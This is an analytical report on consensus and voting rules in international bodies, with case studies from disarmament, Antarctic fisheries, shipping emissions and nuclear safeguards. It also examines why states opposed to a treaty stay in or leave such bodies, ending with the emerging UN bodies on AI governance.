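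Other experiments support the critics of consensus. Banks, Plott and Porter (1988) tested two ways of paying for a public good and found that requiring unanimity made both less efficient. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues let five players take up to 20 units each from a pool of 100. The pool refilled for the next group only if the five took no more than 50 in total. When players decided separately, about two thirds took a sustainable amount, but the rest took so much that the pool nearly always ran out. Groups preserved the pool when they voted and every player had to take the median of the five proposals, but not when the vote bound only three players.

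Hauser and colleagues compared voting with having no common rule and did not test unanimity. But their last result suggests a risk in outvoting a state that can then ignore the decision.

These players were mostly students or people recruited online, and they played for small sums. A state may have industries, weapons or an election at stake, and its delegate often needs the approval of a parliament that took no part in the talks. In the games with four players, everyone was better off if everyone contributed, so no player resembled a government that believes the rule itself would harm it. Players could not threaten one another with tariffs, and a refusal lost them a few tokens within the hour, whereas a state can block a proposal for decades while an older rule it accepts stays in place. The experiments show why a unanimity rule can discourage free riding, but they provide very little evidence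 about how a state that rejects the goal would behave.

### Three bodies that could not decide

The best-known records of blocking come from bodies in which the opponents differ in their legal position.

| Body | Proposal | Main opponents | Were they bound by the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament | Talks on new disarmament treaties | Pakistan since 2009, others at times | There was no treaty yet |
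| Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources | New marine protected areas | China and Russia | Yes, as parties to its convention |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Net-zero framework for shipping | United States and Saudi Arabia | Yes in the American case, by the annex that the framework would amend |

All of them had joined the treaty that the body was implementing. The records therefore show what a determined opponent can do to a body, but not whether a state that has refused to ratify is more likely to do it.

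The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and needs consensus even to adopt its programme of work. Guterres told its members in *Secretary-General Urges Conference on Disarmament to Move Humanity Closer to Peace* that it and its predecessors helped draft the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological and chemical weapons, and nuclear tests. It has produced no treaty since 1996.

The Conference on Disarmament could not adopt even the test ban treaty by consensus. India blocked the text in August 1996, and Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India remained a member of the Conference and never signed the treaty. The General Assembly vote bypassed India's veto over the text, but India can still block the treaty's entry into force, which requires its ratification.

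In 2009 the members agreed to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but Pakistan kept the talks from starting because it feared that a ban would lock in India's lead. Some proposals have failed without an open veto. According to Dalbert, in *No action on CD/1952*, the Iranian ambassador presiding in 2013 dropped his draft programme of work although no delegation had formally opposed it. In 2022 members disagreed over one last paragraph of their annual report and sent the General Assembly only a few lines instead. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints those lines, which contain little more than session dates and a list of presidents. In 2024, 39 other states asked to take part, and members could agree on inviting only 22.

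Emilio Izquierdo Miño, who presided over the Conference at the end of its 2022 session, said that consensus had become "an easy option to use the veto", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2022). Pakistan's representative disagreed when he took over the presidency in August 2026, pointing out that the same body had negotiated its landmark treaties under essentially the same rules, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026). He had an obvious interest in defending the rules, but he was right that they alone cannot explain the change. Consensus worked while the most powerful members wanted treaties and could get the others to agree.

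Governments that lost patience with consensus negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a separate conference, where they could vote. They adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to 1. Voting gave them the strict text they wanted, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

### Protected areas and krill in the Antarctic

The Antarctic commission manages fishing and conservation in the Southern Ocean. In 2009 its members promised a network of protected areas, but they have created only two, the last in 2016, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* (2026). Five more proposals are waiting. At the October 2026 meeting, China and Russia again blocked one of them, a plan by Argentina and Chile to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, as UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected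 areas and krill rules* (2026) reports. Russian fisheries scientists say the plans lack a scientific basis and that conservation is a pretext for closing fishing grounds.

The supporters have tried concessions. They agreed that the Ross Sea area, adopted in 2016, would expire after 35 years, and they have repeatedly revised other proposals to meet the two governments' stated concerns. China has proposed an area in East Antarctica, along with a new definition that would limit the size and duration of such areas. If the other members accepted the definition, they might get more protected areas with less protection in each.

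A veto can block looser conservation rules as well as stricter ones, so conservation-minded members can use it to protect existing limits such as the cap on krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. Members have capped the krill catch in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean at 620,000 tonnes a year since 1991. China has pushed for a higher cap, and Norway proposed one in 2026, but neither could get consensus.

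They could not protect a second rule, from 2009, which spread the catch over several areas so that ships would not take it all from one feeding ground. The rule had an expiry date, and *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) describes how the two governments blocked its renewal. Ships may now take the entire 620,000 tonnes in one place. The fleet reached the cap the following year, and the fishery had to close early for the first time, according to Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025). It closed early again in August 2026.

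A permanent rule needs everyone's consent only once, while a temporary one needs it again at each renewal. Agreeing to an expiry date when negotiating with a reluctant state is therefore a larger concession than it may seem, because that state can veto the rule each time it comes up for renewal.

### The shipping vote that never came

In the shipping dispute, members could have voted. The Net-Zero Framework would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge large ships for emissions above it. It would become part of Annex VI of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships. The parties to that annex can adopt amendments by a two-thirds vote, so the United States, which ratified the annex in 2008, cannot block an amendment alone.

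*Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern as IMO Postpones Global Shipping Carbon Tax* (Schuler, 2025) reports that governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025, after the American delegation had left the talks. They planned to adopt it in October, but after Washington threatened supporters, members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. A motion to adjourn needs only a simple majority, so the opponents won under the kind of rule that critics of consensus recommend.

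Support for the framework recovered a little. At the spring 2026 meeting, 59 states wanted to build on it and 51 wanted to reopen it (Ship & Bunker, *MEPC 84*). If all 110 had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 74 votes. Delegates decided not to force a vote (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026). By September, observers thought at least two thirds of states favoured a central pricing system (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, 2026).

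The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for a possible vote. Five days of talks in late November left important differences unresolved, and members then extended the ordinary committee meeting to include that day, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The talks ended on 4 December without a deal. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* forecasts no carbon price before 2029. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Tuvalu may take the issue to the International Court of Justice.

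The supporters had reasons for caution even if they thought they could win. The opponents included Panama and Liberia, which register a large part of the world's merchant fleet, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). Under MARPOL, parties with half of the world's tonnage can stop an amendment after its adoption. Several oil-producing states also insisted that any framework should rest on consensus, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Without a formal veto, the United States kept the framework from passing by frightening some supporters and finding allies, and changing the voting rule would not have taken away its power to do so.

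### Voting after consensus fails

Many bodies already have a fallback vote but seldom use it. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of formal decision rules but 79% of those followed in practice. Qualified majority voting falls from 22% on paper to 8% in practice. The test ban commission can vote by a two-thirds majority but also seldom does. The possibility of a vote may still encourage an isolated state to settle, but the figures don't measure how often this happens.

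Under the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), two thirds of the members voting can ban trade in a species. In 1989 they banned the ivory trade by 76 votes to 11, against the wishes of several southern African states. Botswana, Zimbabwe and others stayed in the convention but lodged reservations, which exempted them from the ban. The outvoted states also had a realistic hope of changing the decision, and in 1997 the members relaxed the rules for elephants in Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe.

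The climate convention has no voting rule, so chairs have occasionally declared a consensus over an objection. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference overrode Bolivia, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Bolivia remained a party. In Doha two years later, the chair overrode Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. They also remained parties, but in June 2013 they used a dispute over the agenda to keep one of the convention's two permanent subsidiary bodies from working for its entire two-week session. A state that is overruled on one decision can retaliate by blocking a later one that needs consensus.

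### Everyone except the accused

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which later became the OSCE, tried a narrower exception. In January 1992 its members agreed that they could act without the consent of a state that had committed "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This rule, called consensus minus one, covers only political steps that apply outside the state's territory, such as a condemnation or a suspension.

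Members used it that year against Yugoslavia, then made up of Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia, and suspended the country in July. The suspension let the other members condemn the war unanimously. But in 1993 Yugoslavia refused to prolong the conference's monitoring missions in Kosovo, Sandžak and Vojvodina unless it first got its seat back, so the members lost their observers in Kosovo five years before war broke out there. Yugoslavia returned only in November 2000, after the fall of Slobodan Milošević.

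An objection from a single ally is enough to defeat the rule. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members could not expect to suspend Russia this way, because Belarus could object. The 1992 commitments are also political promises that states do not ratify, so the case is more relevant to punishing a member than to cooperating with one that has rejected a treaty.

### Two majorities at once

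The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. They must try for consensus first, but if they fail, they can vote. Under a change agreed in 1990, the decision needs two thirds of the votes, as well as a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrial ones. A decision that passes binds every party, including those that voted against it.

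Suppose 110 developing and 40 industrial countries vote. If 105 of the first group and 15 of the second are in favour, the proposal has 120 of 150 votes but fails because most of the industrial countries oppose it. The rule resembles chamber voting in the Seabed Authority's Council, but these groups are so large that a single state has little influence on either group's result.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so they have not tested whether an outvoted state would stay. No country has ever left, but cheap substitutes and the fund that pays developing countries' extra costs may explain that better than the voting rule does. Also, the parties can bind a minority only on chemicals already on the list. The Kigali Amendment, which added a new group of gases in 2016, binds only the countries that ratify it.

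### Whaling and the right to object

The International Whaling Commission needs three quarters of the votes cast to change its catch limits, but a state that objects in time is exempt from the change. In 1982 members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected.

Norway kept its objection to the ban, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member. Japan gave up its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, and continued hunting under permits for scientific research. In 2018 it asked the commission to allow commercial whaling again, lost by 27 votes to 41, and left the following June. Iceland did not object in 1982, left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the ban.

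These are only three countries, and Japan had other grievances against the commission. Still, the states with an exemption stayed or returned, and those without one left. In return, the other members accepted a ban that does not apply to some of the countries most interested in whaling. They kept Norway and Iceland as members, along with their catch reports and scientists, but did not stop them from hunting.

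An opt-out would have been much less useful to the United States in the shipping dispute than it was to Norway, which could ignore the whaling ban in its own waters without anyone's help. A party to MARPOL can refuse an amendment, but the other parties can still apply the new rules to its ships in their own ports. A shipping company that trades with Europe cannot avoid European ports, so a government that wants to spare it the charge has to prevent the rule from being adopted.

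## What makes an opposed state stay or leave

Norway stayed in the whaling commission and Japan left it, although both governments wanted to hunt whales commercially. People who hold the four views disagree about why states make such choices. Those who would separate technical work from the dispute expect an opposed state to stay for the data or services it receives. Those who would change the treaty expect the state to gradually withdraw unless the terms become acceptable at home. Supporters of a separate tier think it will stay as long as the wider body requires little of it. Defenders of consensus think it stays because it has a veto, while critics think it would stay without one.

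Governments rarely explain why they stay in a body, so their reasons are easiest to compare when a government hostile to the treaty takes office.

### Five explanations and what they predict

| What keeps the state in | What a hostile new government does | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits that only members receive | Stays where leaving would cost it something it wants | States leave bodies that serve them well |
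| Power to block decisions | Stays to use its veto, and leaves if it loses it | Opponents remain in bodies that outvote them |
| Low cost of membership | Stays unless dues or duties grow | States leave cheap bodies and keep expensive ones |
| Pressure from allies | Stays while its allies care about the body | It leaves alone, against its allies' wishes |
| Domestic politics | Leaves if its supporters want it to, whatever the benefits | Membership survives several hostile governments |

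The benefits explanation depends on whether a body can deny its benefits to outsiders. A country that renounced the test ban treaty would lose its right to the monitoring data, but a country that leaves the climate convention still benefits from any emission cuts the others make.

A hostile government may stay in a consensus body mainly to block its decisions, which does the body no good.

Alliances may matter even in organizations unrelated to defence. *The Forces of Attraction* (Davis and Pratt, 2018) links membership in economic institutions to states' security interests. Domestic politics can favour either leaving or staying, since a president may win votes by withdrawing from a body while ministries and parliaments try to keep the country in it.

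### What the records of withdrawal show

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) has the broadest count of withdrawals. It covers 198 countries and 534 formal organizations, meaning treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Using news reports and archives, the two political scientists found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no rising trend. Withdrawals peaked before the Second World War, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations, and again around 1950, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several UN agencies.

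States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members and when their power was declining. The proposed explanation is that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to bargain. A state that expects to grow weaker has more reason to press its demands now than a rising state, which can wait.

In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay one another, because it wanted better terms, particularly for mail from China. The other members agreed to changes during the notice period, and the United States stayed. The same researchers estimate that about 90% of threats to leave an organization are not carried out, and that about half of the states that do leave come back.

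Threats to leave may be more serious in regional organizations. Tverskoi, of the Free University of Berlin, counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits in 73 such organizations between 1945 and 2022. Some states leave without threatening to first, so the counts don't show how often threats lead to exits, but they suggest that members should not dismiss a threat as a bluff.

*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) estimates how much various factors affect whether a state leaves. It uses an earlier version of the withdrawal data, with 493 organizations and 188 withdrawals from 1945 to 2014. Each of the about 162,000 observations is one state's membership of one organization in one year, and the state left in roughly one out of 860.

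The figures below follow from the coefficients in their main model, which holds the other factors constant. Because withdrawal is so rare, doubling the odds makes it practically twice as likely.

| Difference between two memberships | Odds of withdrawal multiplied by | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's largest economy left the year before | 21 | 7 to 63 |
| The state is fully democratic instead of fully autocratic | 3.3 | 1.3 to 8.5 |
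| The state's UN voting record is one point further from the other members' average | 2.9 | 2.1 to 4.0 |
| The organization has an independent secretariat and powers to monitor, enforce and settle disputes, instead of none of these | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| The organization takes binding decisions by majority vote | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| The government has moved between left, centre and right | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 |
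| A party in the country emphasizes national or ethnic identity | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| The organization has twice as many members | 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.65 |

The result on majority voting supports the defenders of consensus, because states were about twice as likely to leave an organization whose other members could outvote them on binding decisions. But the risk was still small. An organization with 100 members would lose one about every nine years at the average rate, and one every four or five years at twice that rate. Many members would accept those losses if they would otherwise have spent decades unable to decide anything.

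The measure of majority voting is also rough, because it records the formal rule and many bodies that are allowed to vote hardly ever do. Researchers disagree about whether powerful organizations lose more members. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) mentions, in its review of the evidence, a later analysis that found no relationship between an organization's authority and withdrawals. That analysis did find fewer withdrawals from organizations whose treaties have a formal amendment procedure. This fits the view that members should be able to change a treaty to meet an objection, although the existence of a procedure doesn't show that anyone used it.

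The most consistent finding is that states leave when their goals differ from those of the other members. This is of limited use here, because every opposed state disagrees with the others by definition. It shows that opposed states are more likely to leave than ordinary members, but not why most of them stay.

The evidence that domestic politics does not drive withdrawal is weaker than it first appears. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that populism and nationalism have not been systematic causes of withdrawal, and the table shows no clear effect of a change of government. But the range for that effect runs from a modest reduction in the odds of withdrawal to almost triple the odds, and a study with so few withdrawals could easily miss a real effect. A shift from left to right is also a poor measure of hostility to a particular treaty, because many right-wing governments do not object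 to most of the bodies they belong to.

A leading economy's departure has a very large effect on whether other states leave, but the effect is hard to interpret. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. They may have followed Britain's example or shared its complaints. Most withdrawals do not set off a series like this. Some clusters of withdrawals come from one government leaving several bodies at once, as Canada did in the early 2010s to save money.

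States also face consequences for leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, found that firms that rate political risk were more likely to downgrade countries after an exit. Other governments were less likely to sign treaties with those countries or elect them to the UN Security Council. These consequences may deter a small country that needs investors or votes. They are less of a threat to the United States, which has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

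The 2024 study followed 532 organizations and found that withdrawals did not generally increase their risk of collapse. The risk rose when founding members left, but organizations that lost an economically powerful member were more likely to survive, perhaps because the remaining members worked together more closely or carried out reforms. The United States is both a founder and the largest economy in many of the bodies it might leave, so these results suggest opposite effects if it withdrew.

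### Members that stop paying or attending

These figures count only formal departures. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* recommends thinking of exit as a process that can start with a threat and continue through a waiting period to an eventual return. Even this broader view leaves out states that stop acting as members without ever giving notice.

A count of withdrawals can miss a state that remains a member but stops contributing, as the United States did at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. In 2011 UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member, and American law forbade further payments to any UN agency that did so. The United States stopped paying its contribution, about a fifth of UNESCO's budget, and lost its vote in 2013. It did not announce its withdrawal until 2017. The data that Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild used record a withdrawal in the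 year it is announced, so they would show the United States, the largest contributor, as an ordinary member for the six years in which it paid nothing.

A state can also withhold money to bargain. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The United States came close to that limit in 1999. Congress then released part of the money on condition that the UN reduce the American share, and in December 2000 the General Assembly lowered the maximum share of the regular budget that any member could be charged from 25% to 22%. The United States got much of what it wanted without giving notice of withdrawal.

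The United States has since fallen far behind again on its payments to the regular budget, the test ban commission and the chemical weapons organization. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas briefly mention these delays as a form of disruption, along with the American refusal to let the World Trade Organization appoint judges to its appeals body. That refusal has kept the appeals body from hearing cases since December 2019, but the United States is still a member.

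Partial exit complicates all five explanations. A state that doesn't pay its dues lowers the cost of its own membership, and it may still receive benefits that the other members finance. Withdrawal statistics would count that state as successfully retained, so organizations that are lenient with debtors would appear more successful than those that expel them.

The withdrawal data also record only whether a state belongs to an organization, not whether it has ratified the treaty that the organization carries out. The United States belongs to the test ban commission but has not ratified the treaty, yet in the data it looks the same as a member that ratified decades ago, so only individual cases can show how opposed states behave.

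### Three atomic energy members outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the longest-running case. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested before 1967, and requires all other parties to accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel have belonged to the IAEA since 1957 but have never joined the treaty. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, Israel is widely believed to have them, and all three would have to give them up to join.

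They can do this because the agency's Statute entered into force in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1970. The treaty's negotiators gave the inspections to the existing agency, and nobody made joining the treaty a condition of agency membership. The IAEA therefore resembles the London Convention and the climate convention, except that the IAEA, as the wider body, carries out the stricter agreement's inspections itself.

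The Statute allows the agency to inspect whatever a state agrees to place under its safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections that verify peaceful use. Suppose a country built two reactors itself and imported a third from a seller that insisted on safeguards. Under a facility-specific agreement, inspectors visit the imported reactor and track its fuel, including plutonium produced from that fuel, but have no right to enter the other two. If the country were a non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would have to declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors could check all three reactors and look for signs of an undeclared fourth.

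Israel, Pakistan and India have safeguards agreements that cover only specific facilities. Inspectors visit Israel's small research reactor at Soreq but not the one at Dimona, where Israel is thought to have made plutonium for weapons. Pakistan's power reactors are under safeguards because it bought them from Canada and China, but its plutonium reactors at Khushab are not. India agreed in 2008 to put only 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards.

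India gained the most from its agreement. Exporting countries had required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, which India refused to do. In September 2008, a month after the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the new agreement, the exporting countries exempted India from that requirement, and India could import uranium and reactors again. Pakistan has acquired reactors that it could not have bought without safeguards. Israel has less to gain commercially, but it takes part in work on nuclear safety and in debates about its neighbours' programmes.

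The other members gain access to plants that inspectors could not otherwise see. All three countries also pay assessed contributions, part of which funds inspections under a treaty they reject. Critics of the Indian agreement objected that it gave India much of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers without requiring disarmament. Imported fuel for civilian reactors would also leave more of India's own uranium for weapons. As with the London Protocol, a state that gains this much from outside the treaty has less reason to join it.

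None of the three can block the agency's decisions. The Board has 35 members, each with one vote. It adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of those voting and decides most other questions by a simple majority. Members usually look for consensus first, as they did on the Indian agreement. Pakistan had complained that the agreement would help India build more weapons, but did not force a vote.

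The Board does vote on the hardest cases. In September 2005 it found by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations. India voted in favour and Pakistan abstained, though neither had joined the treaty that required Iran to have a safeguards agreement.

India has always had a seat on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency because the outgoing Board gives seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and Pakistan has often won election. Israel has never served, because the states of its region have not admitted it to their electoral group, yet it has stayed in the agency for almost 70 years. In 2009 the agency's General Conference, in which all members sit, voted 49 to 45 to call on Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all its facilities. Israel rejected the resolution but did not leave. The power to block Board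 decisions therefore cannot explain why Israel has stayed.

The benefits explanation fits the cases better. North Korea is a useful contrast because it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still left the IAEA. In June 1994, after North Korea had obstructed inspections, the IAEA Board suspended most of the country's technical assistance. North Korea withdrew from the agency three days later. It had lost a benefit of membership while other members were demanding more from it.

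North Korea's case can't settle the matter, because the burden of membership rose just as the benefits fell. For India, Pakistan and Israel, the benefits have been substantial and the burden light, since they choose which facilities inspectors may enter. No one knows whether they would have stayed if the agency had insisted on inspecting everything.

An ally's support has also protected an opposed state's place in the agency. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, other members tried to exclude it, and in September 1982 the General Conference rejected its delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and suspended its participation. It returned the following year after being assured that Israel was still a full member.

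### The American order of January 2026

A single government's decisions about many bodies at once allow another comparison. On 7 January 2026, after an 11-month review of American memberships and treaties, President Trump signed a memorandum to withdraw the United States from 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

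The number makes the break look larger than it is. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list. Many of the other entries are forums, funds or UN offices. Some, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. For UN bodies, the Federal Register text *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. This definition includes the kind of partial exit that the statistics leave out.

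The treaty-based bodies on the list include the climate convention, the International Tropical Timber Organization, the International Renewable Energy Agency, North America's Commission for Environmental Cooperation, the Pacific islands' environment secretariat and an Asian agreement against piracy. The table compares three bodies on the list with five that are not on it.

| Body | On the list? | Can the United States block a decision alone? | What would it lose by leaving? |
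|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | Yes | Yes, on most matters | Its say in the negotiations |
| International Tropical Timber Organization | Yes | No, members can vote | A vote on timber projects and policy |
| International Renewable Energy Agency | Yes | No, it takes three objectors | Policy advice and a vote |
| Test ban commission | No | No, members can vote | Monitoring data and a vote on the network |
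| IAEA | No | No, the Board can vote | A vote on inspections in other countries |
| Chemical weapons organization | No | No, members can vote | A vote on inspections in other countries |
| International Maritime Organization | No | No, members can vote | A vote on rules that foreign ports apply to American ships |
| Antarctic commission | No | Yes | Its veto over catch limits and protected areas |

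The power to block decisions does not distinguish the bodies the United States left from those it stayed in. It gave up a near-veto in the climate convention and kept its seat in several bodies that can outvote it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas read the order as a choice to leave smaller bodies where the country has less influence and which don't match the administration's priorities. They point out that it is staying in the UN, where it has a veto on the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest voting share. Influence may well explain those two cases, but the climate convention isn't small, and the United States had influence there.

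The cost of membership also explains little. The United States decided to leave the renewable energy and timber bodies, which are cheap to belong to, but it is still a member of the UN, to which it owes far more. Pressure from allies is a poor explanation for the decision to leave the climate convention, because the European governments and Japan remained in it and wanted the United States to stay.

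Benefits better explain why a state stays in the security bodies. The order names no organization that inspects nuclear or chemical facilities, although it includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states voluntarily report weapons they buy and sell. An administration that accuses Russia and China of secret nuclear tests has a reason to keep receiving monitoring data, even while it opposes the test ban treaty. It would gain nothing comparable from a renewable energy agency it considers misguided.

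Domestic politics is the explanation that best fits the departures. About a quarter of the bodies on the list deal with climate, clean energy or the environment, and others work on gender equality, migration or development, all causes that many of the president's supporters dislike. But many of those supporters also dislike arms control treaties, and the test ban commission is not on the list. Plausibly, domestic politics made some bodies targets and concrete benefits protected others.

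This comparison is only suggestive. The same president made all the choices after one review, so the 66 bodies are not 66 independent tests. A body's absence from the list also does not prove that the government valued it. The International Seabed Authority, for example, is not on the list, but the United States is only an observer there and has no membership to end.

The list also excludes departures the administration had already decided on. It had announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization a year earlier, and the United States' third departure from UNESCO is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. The benefits explanation does not easily account for the World Health Organization withdrawal, because the organization shares outbreak information that the United States has good reason to want. The government may have expected to get that information anyway, or it may have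 cared more about its quarrel with the organization over Covid-19.

The list may not be final either. According to the order, the president is still reviewing further findings, so the test ban commission and the IAEA could still be added.

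## How existing AI bodies deal with members that disagree

The American order of January 2026 named none of the main international bodies on artificial intelligence (AI), although American officials had already told the UN that they rejected global governance of AI. Staying in these bodies requires very little of a government, since most of them ask states only to talk, share research or endorse principles. Only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty that states can sign and ratify.

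| Body | Who takes part | What it asks of states | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | Nothing, though states may nominate experts | The General Assembly appoints the members and can vote; the experts write the reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, academics and others | Discussion for up to two days a year | The co-chairs write a summary |
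| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Laws or other measures to protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | Parties adopt their rules of procedure by consensus |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | Shared research and joint tests | Informal agreement |
| OECD partnership | 44 members in 2024 | Support for non-binding principles and joint projects | Consensus |
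| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchanges of views and warnings of incidents | Both must agree |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the first two bodies on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel's experts serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. Each year they summarize existing research on AI's risks and benefits in a report that may not prescribe policy. They present it at the Dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York.

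The resolution gives an opponent very little to block. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United States decided in January 2026 to leave, governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The AI panel's reports do not need such approval. The two co-chairs of the Dialogue write its summary, so no delegation has to agree to it.

An objection could matter more in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The resolution contains no voting rule for these consultations. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, one government could weaken the text or prevent it. In the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and may decide whether to continue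 both bodies. It can make that decision by vote.

The panel and the Dialogue may deal only with non-military AI. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The July draft applied the limit to both bodies, and the final resolution kept that wording. The mandate may have been weakened to reassure the military powers, but the drafts don't show who asked for the change.

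### The American position at each step

The Trump administration let the AI resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that at the same meeting the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. American diplomats were present and willing to vote alone, so they probably chose not to call for a vote on the AI resolution. The concession was small, since the other states could have outvoted them.

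A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The Dialogue then formally launched on 25 September, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*.

The United States openly opposed the panel on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. It asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes her refusing to "cede authority over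 AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticizing the selection as opaque.

Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian expert, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions. Under a consensus rule, Ukraine could have held up the whole list over that one member, and so could the country that opposed the panel itself.

The vote is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the United States had begun to call votes on many subjects. In December 2025 its delegate said that it negotiated "selectively", where it saw a chance to advance American priorities. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* reports the European Union's complaint that nearly all the resolutions one committee had previously adopted by consensus went to a vote that year. The United States was evidently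 choosing which UN work to oppose, since the General Assembly appointed an American to a UN inspection unit without a vote at the same February meeting.

Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel, so it can draw on American expertise despite the American vote. They serve as individuals, and the Secretary-General chose the candidates after an open call, so their membership is weak evidence of their government's cooperation. Two Chinese experts also serve on the panel.

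About 1,500 delegates came to the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The panel had published a preliminary report a week earlier, warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities.

According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and access to the technology) first in their written submissions before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. China had already urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". These bodies therefore face disagreement beyond the American objection, and many governments value the Dialogue for reasons that have little to do with controlling dangerous systems.

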